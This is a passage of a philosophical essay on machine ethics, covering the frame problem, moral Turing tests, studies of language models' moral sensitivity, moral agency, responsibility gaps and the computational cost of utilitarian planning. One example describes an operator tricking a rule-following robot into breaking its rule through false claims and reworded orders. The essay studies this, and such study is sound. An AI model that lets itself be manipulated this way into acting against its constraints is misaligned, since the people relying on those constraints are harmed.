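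Stahl says he has reached many of the same conclusions as Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI. Dennett, whom Stahl does not mention, thought that many of Dreyfus's complaints were close to the frame problem.

Dreyfus saw a regress in any attempt to use rules to tell a computer which facts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. A robot making tea needs to register that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to register the patch of shelf that the cup was covering. The robot therefore has to recognise its context, but it can do that only by picking out the context's relevant features, which requires a wider context, and so on.

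People solve this problem somehow, though not perfectly. Dennett can make a midnight snack without first considering whether mayonnaise dissolves knives, but he also points out how often people fail to foresee obvious obstacles when they move a piano. He calls the frame problem "everyone's problem" and offers no solution. His version therefore gives less support to the idea that machines in particular cannot tell what matters. Much of the difficulty also comes from assuming that a mind or program stores facts as something like sentences and draws inferences from them, though some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks as well.

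In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs applied the frame problem to moral decisions. He noticed that existing programs for ethical reasoning assumed that the machine already had the morally relevant facts, such as whether a soldier was surrendering. To show how much this assumption leaves unexplained, he imagined a robot whose only ethical rule forbids it to knock down a tower of drink cans unless the tower belongs to its operator.

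The robot refuses an order to knock down somebody else's red tower of cans. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, and it drives through the cans because nobody has given it a rule connecting "go straight" with knocking things down. When Briggs adds that rule, the operator says the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is really green. After Briggs fixes that, the operator says the owner has given him the tower. A stricter version rejects any explanation from someone who has given it a forbidden order. It can't be fooled this way, but it is useless to an honest user who forgets which tower is whose and tries to explain.

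Every version applies its rule correctly to the facts it has. The later failures happen because the relevant facts include what the operator knows and wants, which no camera can show directly. Briggs thinks the problem can be solved in principle, although a solution may be far off.

### The Moral Turing Test and the circle

Stahl anticipates the objection that he is assuming only humans can grasp meaning, and he turns to a test that is supposed to avoid the question.

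In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a computer, and tries to tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). In their Moral Turing Test, the conversation is restricted to morality, and the machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they would by guessing. If they were right in 52 of 100 conversations, they would be doing about as well as guessing, but if they were right in 80, the machine would clearly have failed.

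The test is attractive because nobody has to decide beforehand which moral theory is correct. Utilitarians and Kantians answer many questions differently, but both are human, so a machine can give either answer without revealing that it is a machine.

Allen, Varner and Zinser saw that an interrogator might also recognise a machine because it behaved *better* than people. They therefore suggested a comparative version of the test, in which the interrogator reads about the actions of a human and a machine and judges whether one is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the interrogator does not judge it to be the less moral one. That standard might still be too low because, as DeBaets (2014) says in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, people behave in ways that we might not accept from machines.

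Stahl has his own doubts about the test. Some people might fail it because they argue badly or because the interrogator finds their views immoral, and a machine that talks well about morality might still act badly. But he accepts the test for the sake of argument and expects computers to fail it. To pass, a computer would have to know about the inner states of moral agents, how people come to hold each other responsible, and what morality their society accepts. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning is its use in the language. To understand moral words, a computer would have to take part in using and developing them, which Stahl thought computers could not do.

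Stahl points out that this is circular, since joining in moral talk requires understanding it, which in turn requires joining in. Children learn it anyway. A three-year-old who shouts "not fair" when her brother gets more cake may only half understand the word. Her parents explain that it is his birthday, and she understands the word slightly better next time. Stahl thinks a computer would need to learn in a similar way, which would require an ability to learn, a body, emotions and a way of dealing with others as equals. He does not think programmers could supply the meanings directly, because situations are too complex.

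Stahl's conclusion concerns only the computers of 2004, and he says it would be quite difficult to show that no computer will ever understand meaning. He concedes that a computer that could pass Turing's original test could probably pass the moral one too, so his question becomes the familiar one about artificial intelligence. He also leaves open whether people should hold computers responsible, since there may be good reasons to do so even if computers are not moral agents. He later developed this idea under the name "quasi-responsibility".

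### What language models do to the prediction

Stahl predicts that computers will miss morally relevant facts and reveal that they are computers when they talk about morality. Researchers can test this prediction. Stahl also claims that understanding requires a body and a life shared with others. No test of behaviour can refute this claim, because anyone who holds it can say that a successful machine has found the right words without understanding them.

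The prediction looks much weaker than it did in 2004. Language models can discuss why somebody pushed an old lady, and researchers have tried versions of the Moral Turing Test on them. Philosophers still disagree about the test. Bohn defends it in *The Moral Turing Test*, and he published another defence in 2025 after Diane Proudfoot wrote about it. But a machine can discuss a case well and still fail to notice what matters in it, and whoever wrote the case has already left out most of the irrelevant facts.

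Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) studied this difficulty in *Discerning What Matters*. In their first experiment, six language models and a group of people answered questions about 12 short moral cases from earlier research. They had to identify the relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgment and say what else they would need to know. Another 590 people, who were not philosophers and knew little beyond the details given in the cases, then compared pairs of answers. No model's answers did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and four models' answers did significantly better at identifying relevant features.

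GPT-4o did best of the four models. Its score implies that people would prefer its list of features to the human one about 58 percent of the time, a modest lead. The researchers used only the best human answer for each case, which favored the human side, but the published cases may have been in the models' training data.

For their second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at finding the facts that mattered. This result is much closer to the failure Stahl predicted. It also suggests that whoever wrote the tidy cases had already done some of the sorting of relevant facts from irrelevant ones for the models, as the nurse does for JEREMY.

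A newer study by an overlapping group reached a more optimistic result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions. The distractions were emotional short stories, irrelevant details added to the case, or an unrelated chat history. With distractions, the models often listed a different number of relevant features, but the content of the lists stayed similar. The researchers contrast this result with the earlier experiments and with *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the stories.

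The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the newer study measured stability rather than correctness. A model that overlooked the lorry both times would count as stable. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the undistracted cases. They also used a program to score how similar two lists are in meaning. A list could lose one item and still score as very similar, even though one item can turn a rescue into a murder in Stahl's example. The study does show that irrelevant material, at least of these kinds, no longer disrupts models as badly as one might have expected.

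Stahl's prediction was partly wrong. Computers can now pick out the morally relevant facts in many written cases, sooner than he expected, but nobody has shown that they do it reliably when no one has sorted the facts for them. His doubt that programmers could write the meanings in directly has held up better, since language models acquire most of their abilities by learning from text.

### Whether finding the facts requires understanding them

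*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the claim about understanding back to John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows rules to produce fluent answers to questions in Chinese, without understanding the Chinese. Stevan Harnad added in 1990 that a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. At some point the symbols have to connect to something outside language, such as perception or dealings with other people. Critics of language models argue that training on text alone cannot provide this connection, however large the model is. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) states the strongest version of this view in its title.

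Philosophers now use Wittgenstein, on whom Stahl relied, to argue both for and against the view that a machine's words can have meaning. After a language model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that this training brings models into practices governed by norms, so their words do have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense. The training resembles the way parents correct a three-year-old's use of "fair", and if Gubelmann is right, it would give a machine a way into Stahl's circle.

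*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the comparison, arguing that the model does not understand a reward as a reason and cannot reflect on whether to accept it. A child can object that it was her brother's birthday last week too. A language model can also produce an objection, but the two sides would disagree about whether it was objecting or only generating the words.

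How much a body matters depends partly on what counts as a body. DeBaets agrees with Stahl that a moral agent needs embodiment and learning, and adds that it needs empathy and must aim at the good. But her agent could make its decisions in one place and act in another, and she thinks people will probably be able to build it. A program that sends porters to move a patient might already meet her requirement for a body, but it would not meet Stahl's, because he wants the machine to share a life with the people it deals with.

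Even if the critics are right that computers do not grasp meaning, Stahl still has to show that computers therefore cannot tell which facts matter. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* agrees with him that the models do not understand, but it gives a reason to doubt this further step. It argues that the models get around the problem of connecting words to the world by using text from people who have already made the connection. A model might then flag the lorry because people who write about pushing somebody into a street tend to mention traffic. This would probably work less well in a case unlike anything people have written about, and the paper describes the models' failures as structural features that developers cannot simply fix.

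*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates meaning with the humans, in the conditions under which they take a model's output to mean something. This account works well for a program that gives advice. When the program prints "P may be going into shock", the nurse supplies the understanding and can act on it. The account is less reassuring when the program makes the decision, since it could assign the intensive-care bed without anyone reading its reasons.

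Suppose the doctor's promise to give A the bed appears in one line of a forty-page record. A program that points out that line to her has helped, whether or not it understands what a promise is. Before letting the program assign the bed on its own, the hospital would need to know how often the program misses such lines in real records, which experiments with short invented cases cannot measure.

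## Whether a decision role requires a moral agent

Suppose the hospital's program no longer misses anything, including the doctor's promise to A, and gives that promise as much weight as a good doctor would. Many philosophers would still object to letting it assign the bed, because they think a machine is the wrong kind of thing to hold such a position, however well it chooses. They reject step 5 of the case for machine decision-makers, the inference that a machine that chooses well is qualified to hold the role. But advising, deciding and answering for a decision are different jobs, so an objection can rule a machine out of one without ruling it out of another.

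### Intentions and feelings

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), checks computers against a standard philosophical account of action. According to this account, a person acts only if five conditions hold:

1. She has mental states that give her a reason to act, including an intention to do it.
2. She does something outwardly, such as moving her arm.
3. Her mental states cause the movement.
4. The movement has an effect.
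5. The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can more or less meet the last four conditions. For example, when the hospital's program changes its internal state, it sends a message to the porters, who move A into the bed and leave B in the corridor. She argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and because an intention has to come from the agent's freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both want to stop her doing something reprehensible and have a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack doesn't, and the difference is that John freely formed an intention to shoot.

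Programs that learn are unpredictable too, so someone might reply that they may also be free. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles a person's in the way that matters morally. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that computers are free, but it also means we don't know that they "can never be" independent moral agents, as she concludes.

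Johnson is more persuasive when she describes what computers are. Soldiers bury a landmine, and years later a child steps on it and dies. Nobody intended to kill that child, and the mine has no mental states. But the explosion differs from a lightning strike because somebody designed the mine to explode under pressure and somebody else put it there. Likewise, she thinks that when a computer system does something, however complex the system is, its designer and user act together with it. If she is right, the hospital can't say that the program alone decided to leave B in the corridor. The hospital can still let the program's output determine who gets the bed, as long as it accepts that the decision is also the hospital's.

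The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma ties moral agency to accountability. An accountable being must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong, and he thinks both abilities probably presuppose consciousness. It makes sense to praise or punish only a being that can feel something like pride or shame. This is a reason not to punish a machine, but we rely on many things we would never punish. Himma's argument therefore excludes a machine only from roles whose holder must answer for the decisions.

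Véliz (2021) argues more broadly, in *Moral zombies*, that acting for a moral reason requires caring about something, and that caring requires the ability to feel. Véliz compares algorithms to the zombies of philosophy, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but have no experiences. The likeness is partial, since algorithms do only some of the things that people do, but they also do them without feeling anything. A robot that offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping is only following an instruction. Her aching arms are not a reason for the robot, because it has no experience of aching arms. Véliz therefore concludes that any explicit ethical agent, in Moor's sense, would also have to be a full one.

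One claim is that a machine that does the right thing does not do it for a moral reason. The other is that a machine without feelings will sometimes do the wrong thing, and the hospital should care much more about this one. In support of it, Véliz imagines a programmer who tells an algorithm not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. But we ought to vaccinate children even though it makes them cry. The programmer can add an exception for vaccinations, but the algorithm will still go wrong in the next case that nobody thought of.

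Like Stahl's example of the old lady, this is mainly an argument against writing the rules by hand. The hospital can't use it to work out how often a program that learned from examples would make mistakes, or whether doctors would make fewer. Véliz also wrote in 2021 that you cannot persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons. People now argue with chatbots every day, and the chatbots often change their answers. Véliz could reply that this isn't persuasion because nothing matters to a chatbot, but that would defend her claim about reasons, not her claim about results.

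Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an entity without consciousness could in principle have four capacities that moral agency requires: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them. In one of her examples, a man called Aleks can take a quick path home and injure a bystander, or take a slow path and injure nobody. Suppose a robot faces the same choice. It notices the bystander, counts the injury as a reason against the quick path, and takes the slow one, but it would have taken the quick one if nobody had been there. Feelings help people notice such things and act on them, but Semler thinks it doesn't matter how the agent gets the information.

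Whether moral understanding requires consciousness is a harder question. Semler points out that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, and why, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. But Véliz doesn't require us to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has felt other pains. Semler admits that the people in her examples have all felt something, and she calls her claim about understanding partly speculative. Her examples show that defenders of the consciousness requirement need to explain what having felt something contributes to understanding, but they don't rule out such an explanation.

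Semler is right that even if machines could be moral agents, some decisions might still call for a conscious agent. But someone who opposes robot judges for this reason has to say what consciousness would contribute to sentencing. For example, a defendant may want a judge who knows what it is like to be afraid of prison. This would be a reason to have human judges, but a much weaker reason to have humans assign hospital beds.

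### An agent without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count something as an agent if it can change its state in response to a stimulus (interactive), change its state without a stimulus (autonomous), and change the rules by which its state changes (adaptable). Whether it has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer chooses to look at. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a threshold defined on those features, and evil if any action violates it. The agent doesn't need free will, emotions or mental states, and it doesn't need to be responsible for anything.

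Suppose the hospital's program re-ranks patients whenever a new one arrives, and during the night as their waiting times grow. Every month it adjusts the weight it gives each symptom according to which patients survived. A nurse watching the screen would see that the program is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. If the threshold is that nobody should wait more than four hours while a suitable bed is free, the program is good until it first breaches that threshold.

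A programmer who can read the code, however, sees a fixed formula that turns last month's survival figures into this month's weights. At her level of abstraction the rules never change, so the program isn't adaptable. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use this difference between the user's and the designer's views against Floridi and Sanders. They argue that an agent that cannot modify the table controlling it is not a moral agent, even if it looks like one to its users, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

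Véliz objects that it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent without also evaluating it as a responsible one. This may be too strict, because Floridi and Sanders are free to define the term as they like, and their definition has a use. An inspector can record that the program broke the four-hour limit on Tuesday without first deciding whether it has a mind. But an inspector can also record that a lift failed its safety test without judging the lift morally. Their definition makes it easy to call the program a moral agent, but doing so doesn't make the program any better qualified for the decision role. The hospital still has to choose the threshold, and B's family still has to find a person to complain to.

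### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better technology could not remove. They found existing objections too contingent, according to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about their paper of the same year. For example, the objection that robots can't tell soldiers from civilians fails once they can.

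They first argue that no set of rules can completely capture moral judgement, because somebody always has to see whether a rule applies and whether the case is an exception. Machines, they say, can only follow rules and so cannot exercise moral judgement. The claim about rules is less controversial than it may sound. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that nearly every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and Ross advised anyone with conflicting duties to study the situation until they form a considered opinion.

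The claim about machines is more doubtful. Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines, and that a machine might deliberate much as we do, without a moral rulebook. A program that has learned from ten thousand past decisions may respond to an exception that nobody wrote down. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that even an adaptable machine cannot depart from its algorithm. This is true, but it may not matter much, since a doctor can't depart from her brain chemistry either. The patients need the program to recognise the exceptions, and the hospital can test whether it does.

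Purves and colleagues have another argument, which applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. They imagine a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does it out of hatred, and a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules without being moved by any moral consideration. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting such people. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath because it cannot take anything as a reason. They conclude that there is always a moral reason against letting it decide whom to kill.

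They accept that other considerations can outweigh this reason, for instance if the weapons make far fewer mistakes than soldiers. One of their own examples, a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians, shows how easily that could happen. The objection applies to this mine because it chooses whom to kill and has no reasons for its choice. It does not apply to an ordinary mine, which kills whoever steps on it without making a choice. But the first mine would have spared the child in Johnson's example, whom the ordinary mine kills, so the objection should not count for much.

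A coin has no reasons either, but if A and B had equal claims to the bed, the hospital might toss one, and few people would compare it to a sociopath. The hospital would have a good reason to toss the coin, because it gives both patients the same chance. It might also have a good reason to use the program, because more patients survive. Purves and colleagues could reply that the program, unlike the coin, picks A because of something about A. Even so, their argument is only a reason against letting the program decide, which the hospital can weigh against the program's benefits. The doctor could still take the program's advice, because she can act for the right reasons herself.

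### Adam and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises an objection that applies even to machines that only give advice. He imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors make every effort, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

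Sparrow compares Adam, who uses an app to help with a moral dilemma, with Brian, who uses one to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide what is wrong with his car. Sparrow sees nothing wrong with what Brian and Charles do, but he considers Adam's thinking shallow because a moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, whereas anybody could do Brian's sum for him. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about his own decision, not the app's deliberations. Sparrow also thinks that the most valuable moral advice comes from people who have faced something similar, and that its force depends partly on the life they have led, whereas a machine has not led a life.

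Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that an AI called Hal has spent enough time with Adam to predict most of his choices. Adam is distressed, time is running out and nobody else knew his father as well as he did. He considers tossing a coin, then asks Hal what would best fit his values and his father's. He knows that he will have to live with the decision either way. Gogoshin doesn't think we would criticise this Adam, and points out that he remains responsible. Gogoshin also doubts that advice always needs a respected source. You might read a moral message on a tea towel and decide to take it seriously while knowing nothing about who wrote it.

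The two stories differ in what Adam does as well as in what the machine knows. The first Adam hands over the problem and stops thinking about it, while the second keeps working on it. The first Adam would be just as shallow if he had asked a human ethicist and written down the answer without thinking further. Sparrow accepts that anyone can usefully explain a moral theory or supply a relevant fact, although he thinks such explanations often fail to move people. His argument is therefore a warning about how to use an adviser and about what a machine's advice will lack, not a reason to do without advisers.

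Sparrow's argument also works better for a son's decision than for a hospital's. Adam's decision should depend on his relationship with Zack, so two sons might rightly choose differently. But if two doctors on the same ward gave the bed to different patients because of their life histories as doctors, the patients could reasonably complain. In many official roles, we want the decision to be the same whoever makes it. Sparrow could say that a doctor must still make the hospital's decision her own before she can act on it with integrity. But the patients might reasonably care more about being treated alike than about the doctor's integrity.

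### If a machine cannot do wrong

In *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing* (2017), Talbot, Jenkins and Purves argue that robots should do whatever has the best consequences, even if act utilitarianism is false as a theory of what people should do. They argue that robots lack consciousness and so cannot act for reasons, and that only agents can violate a duty. An avalanche that kills a skier has done nothing wrong, even though it would have been better if it had missed him. If robots are like the avalanche in this respect, rules such as "do not kill one person to save five" don't apply to them, but some of their movements still lead to better outcomes than others. Most people who deny that machines are moral agents conclude instead that we should give them less to do.

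This would answer the Andersons' objection that JEREMY's theory can justify killing one person to save five. According to Talbot and colleagues, the theory might be wrong for the nurse and still be the right standard for a robot.

But the people who build the robot are agents with moral duties. Talbot and colleagues accept this and argue that it is sometimes wrong to build a robot that behaves as a robot should. They add that designers who are uncertain about morality may be permitted, or even obliged, to build robots that follow a moral view the designers believe is false.

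Restoring the designers' duties removes most of the original freedom. If the hospital must not break its promise to A, it must not install a program that it knows will break the promise. Otherwise, it could escape any duty by automating it. Johnson's account leads to the same conclusion, because in it the program acts together with the people who designed it and switched it on. The argument may make a difference in rare cases where nobody intended or foresaw what the machine is about to do.

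### Who is to blame

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have clear, direct consequences. These accounts are harder to apply to machines that learn. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for cases where such a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. He argued that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it, and that the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do once it has learned from new experience. He thought the machine could not take the blame either.

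Sparrow used similar reasoning about autonomous weapons in 2007. If one kills a civilian, he argued, we cannot fairly blame the programmers, the commander or the weapon. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The hospital can answer for using its program without foreseeing each mistake. Suppose the program makes 1,000 decisions a year, and tests suggest that about five will be serious mistakes. Nobody can say in advance that B's will be one of the five, but the hospital knows roughly how many to expect and chose to accept them. It can answer for that choice, for example by showing that its doctors used to make ten such mistakes. If it lets the program go on learning with nobody checking, it may no longer know even roughly how many mistakes to expect, and it would then be responsible for not checking.

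Johnson makes the same point about a program that plants worms in other people's computers and learns to do it better. The designer and user may not know exactly what the program does, but this only means that they are taking a risk with other people's property. Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that the designer retains strong moral responsibility even when an agent can modify its entire controlling table.

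These replies don't close the gap completely. Everyone might have taken care, tested the program and watched the figures, and B might still have died because of a mistake for which perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same can happen with a careful doctor, and we don't conclude that hospitals should stop using doctors. The more important difference is that B's family can ask the doctor what she was thinking. If the program made the decision, the hospital has to appoint somebody who understands the program well enough to explain its decision and has the authority to put things right.

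Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, think the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly, not who is responsible. Fairness is just as important in the hospital. The doctors' ten mistakes might fall on all sorts of patients, while the program's five all fall on people with a rare disease missing from its data. Those patients would be worse off even though the total number of mistakes had halved.

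Schieman has the opposite worry, and thinks it would be far scarier if many of us came to share the blame for wrongful killings by machines acting on our behalf than if nobody were accountable. Citizens of a democracy that sends robots to war might share the blame in this way. The worry also shows that finding somebody to blame achieves little on its own, because a hospital could always name a junior doctor who had no power to change the program.

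Stahl replied in 2006 by treating responsibility as something people ascribe to each other for a purpose. We hold people responsible partly to compensate victims, discourage harm and improve future behaviour. If we can achieve these aims by holding a computer responsible, we may do so without first deciding whether it is a person or an agent. He called this "quasi-responsibility" to distinguish it from ordinary responsibility.

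The hospital could set this up by registering the program, putting money aside for its victims, and suspending it after a serious mistake until somebody has corrected the fault. B's family would get compensation, and the next patient would be safer. Discouraging harm is more difficult, because the program isn't afraid of suspension, although the company that sells it may be. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* goes further, arguing that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so useful ones will need to interpret blame from people and respond to it appropriately. For example, a soldier could shout at a robot that it had shot at a farmer, and the robot would then take more care with farmers.

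Véliz would call some of this theatre, since a robot does not value its freedom and locking it in a cell punishes nobody. She worries more that blaming the machine will let the people who designed, bought and supervised it escape blame, and that they will be more careless next time. Whether quasi-responsibility has this effect depends on who pays. A company that has to pay has a reason to be careful, but Véliz is right if the money comes from a public fund and the case is closed once the program has been "punished".

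Quasi-responsibility thus gives a machine some of what the holder of a decision role needs to be answerable, but only while people take responsibility for the machine. The responsibility gap is a serious problem when a machine makes the decisions and its owners have not arranged for anyone to answer for it. A machine that only advises a doctor creates no such gap, as long as the doctor really decides. If she has thirty seconds to approve each recommendation, she may take the blame for decisions she had no real chance to make.

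### Jobs a computer should not have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that could imitate a psychotherapist. He was disturbed that some people saw it as a step towards automating psychotherapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, including the work of judges and therapists, whether or not they can. He thought such work requires wisdom, and also respect, understanding and love between people, which a machine cannot give.

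Moor disagreed in a 1979 article that asked whether there are decisions computers should never make. He thought a computer's competence is an empirical question. We can examine its record, or the way it reaches its decisions, and compare it with a person doing the same job. If a computer turned out to be a fairer judge than people, refusing to use it would mean accepting avoidable injustice. He also wanted to know the wider consequences of letting it decide. His one exception was that people should not let computers decide what our basic goals and values are, or which should come first.

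Moor's exception separates the two halves of step 2 in the hospital case. A computer may estimate A's chance of surviving the ambulance journey if its record is good enough, but it may not decide whether the number of survivors matters more than the years of life saved, because that is a choice between basic values. Once people have made this choice, the computer can apply it.

The division is less clear in practice. If nobody tells the program whether to count survivors or years of life, and it learns from the ward's past decisions, it will pick up some balance between the two that nobody chose. To respect Moor's exception, the hospital would have to find out what balance the program had learned and decide whether it agreed.

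MacIntosh, in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), defends a much larger transfer of power, in which autonomous machines would make the law as well as administer and enforce it. Moor could accept a machine that applies the law well. But making law often requires choosing between values, such as privacy and safety, and Moor reserved those choices for people.

Weizenbaum's position is strongest where the relationship is part of what people want from the job. A widow who goes to a therapist may want somebody to understand her grief, and a program that understands nothing would not give her that, even if it said all the right things. Calling the program an adviser wouldn't help, since in therapy the conversation is the service. A court is a harder case, because a convicted man may feel that only another person can show him the respect he is owed, or he may prefer a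 machine that ignores his accent. Moor would want to find out what such people prefer and how they fare, and Weizenbaum's argument gives no reason not to.

Sison and Redín take up van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Many jobs involve only the first. A therapy dog works in a morally charged situation, but nobody asks it to decide how to care for a patient. Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls, also has no moral role. It estimates from the caller's breathing whether there is a risk of a heart attack and tells the human operator, who decides what to do.

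Sison and Redín also argue that a machine skilled in a single area is not a moral agent, because moral agency covers the whole of life. They are probably right about agency, but that doesn't mean a decision role requires a moral agent. A hospital choosing someone to allocate beds doesn't ask whether she is a good daughter. But it might want to know whether she would refuse an order to favour the director's friends, and here a machine has the same weakness as the robot soldier ordered to shoot prisoners.

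### Losing the skill

Unlike the objections so far, Shannon Vallor's would apply even to a machine that was conscious, accountable and wise. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she compares moral skills with the skills that craftsmen lost when factories automated their work. Like van Wynsberghe and Robbins, she draws on Aristotle, and she thinks people learn to judge well by practising on cases with real consequences. If machines take over those cases, people get less practice, and their judgement may weaken or never develop. She discusses soldiers whose weapons decide for them and families who leave the care of relatives to robots. She also thinks technology could improve our moral skills if we designed and used it for that purpose.

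Formosa and Ryan reply to this worry by saying that we shouldn't keep making worse decisions just to make them ourselves. Their reply works against Vallor too. We also don't normally object when the person who is best at a certain kind of decision makes most of them.

But deskilling is a particular problem for the arrangement the other objections point to, where a machine decides and people remain answerable. Suppose a ward's doctors used to make forty difficult bed decisions a year, and now the program makes all of them. Five years later it recommends something terrible, and a doctor who has never made such a decision herself has to recognise this and overrule it. She may have the authority to answer for the program but lack the judgement to do it well.

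An adviser can cause the same loss if people simply follow it. The hospital could ask its doctors to write down their own decision in some cases before they see the program's, and then discuss the differences. This would take time, and a few patients might do worse because the doctor's choice prevailed. But the doctors would keep practising making these decisions, and the hospital would learn which cases the program gets wrong.

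## Mathematical results on listing every action and consequence

The hospital's program compared three actions it could take for A and B, but step 1 of the case for letting it decide is that a machine lists *every* available action. Whether a machine can do that depends on how long the list is and how much work each item takes, not on whether the machine understands promises or can take the blame.

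### Counting with a perfect oracle

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, first simplifies the machine's task by giving it an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly returns the moral value of any outcome. The machine only has to find the highest value, without predicting or evaluating anything itself.

If a machine can perform only one of n actions, it queries the oracle n times. If it weighs several kinds of value that add up, such as pleasure and fairness, it makes n queries for each kind. A computer could do this for a million actions without difficulty.

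Listing and weighing every option gets harder when the machine can combine actions. Suppose a surgeon can do four things: ask the patient for her consent, sedate her, operate, and phone her daughter. Operating is good with sedation and horrible without it, so the machine can't value each action separately and add up the results. It has to evaluate every set of actions. Each action is either in the set or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sets, or 15 if we leave out doing nothing. For n actions, there are 2ⁿ – 1 sets to evaluate.

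Order matters too, because asking for consent is useless once the patient is asleep. If each order counts as a different plan, there are 4 plans with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four, or 64 altogether. For a larger number of actions, n, the total is about 2.7 times n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

| Possible actions | Sets of actions | Ordered plans |
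| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion questions a second, a computer would get through the million sets in the bottom row in about a thousandth of a second, but the ordered plans would take it some 210 years. With 60 actions, even the unordered sets would take about 37 years. Faster computers don't help much. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle about ten more actions if order doesn't matter, and only two more if it does.

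If the values of the plans follow no pattern, the machine has to evaluate every plan, because any plan it skipped might be the best one. If the values follow a pattern, it may be able to skip nearly all of them. For example, if phoning the daughter does the same amount of good whatever else the surgeon does, the machine can decide separately whether the surgeon should phone her. The difficulty arises when one action changes how much good another does.

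Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the time needed to solve it exactly grows faster than any fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Stenseke shows that limiting the length of plans can make the problem of listing every action and its consequences tractable. With at most two actions per plan, 20 possible actions yield only 400 ordered plans. But that limit would exclude a medical plan consisting of consent, sedation and surgery, which has three actions.

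Other moral theories can be much easier to apply. Stenseke reports a study by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to check whether a plan is permissible. If the theory forbids certain kinds of action, such as lying, a program can find them by reading through the plan once. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Stenseke points out, however, that rules are only this fast if somebody has already worked out what counts as a lie and whether lying is wrong in every situation the machine will meet. Briggs's robot, for example, checked its rule about drink cans very quickly but still knocked them over.

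### Without the oracle

A real machine has to work out for itself what its actions will probably cause. One common method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities given its causes. Stenseke's network for a runaway trolley has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed, whether somebody pulls the lever, and whether the trolley is heading for five people.

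The most direct way to find the probability that it is heading for the five is to add up the probabilities of all 128 combinations of the other seven variables. With 40 variables in total, there would be about 550 billion combinations.

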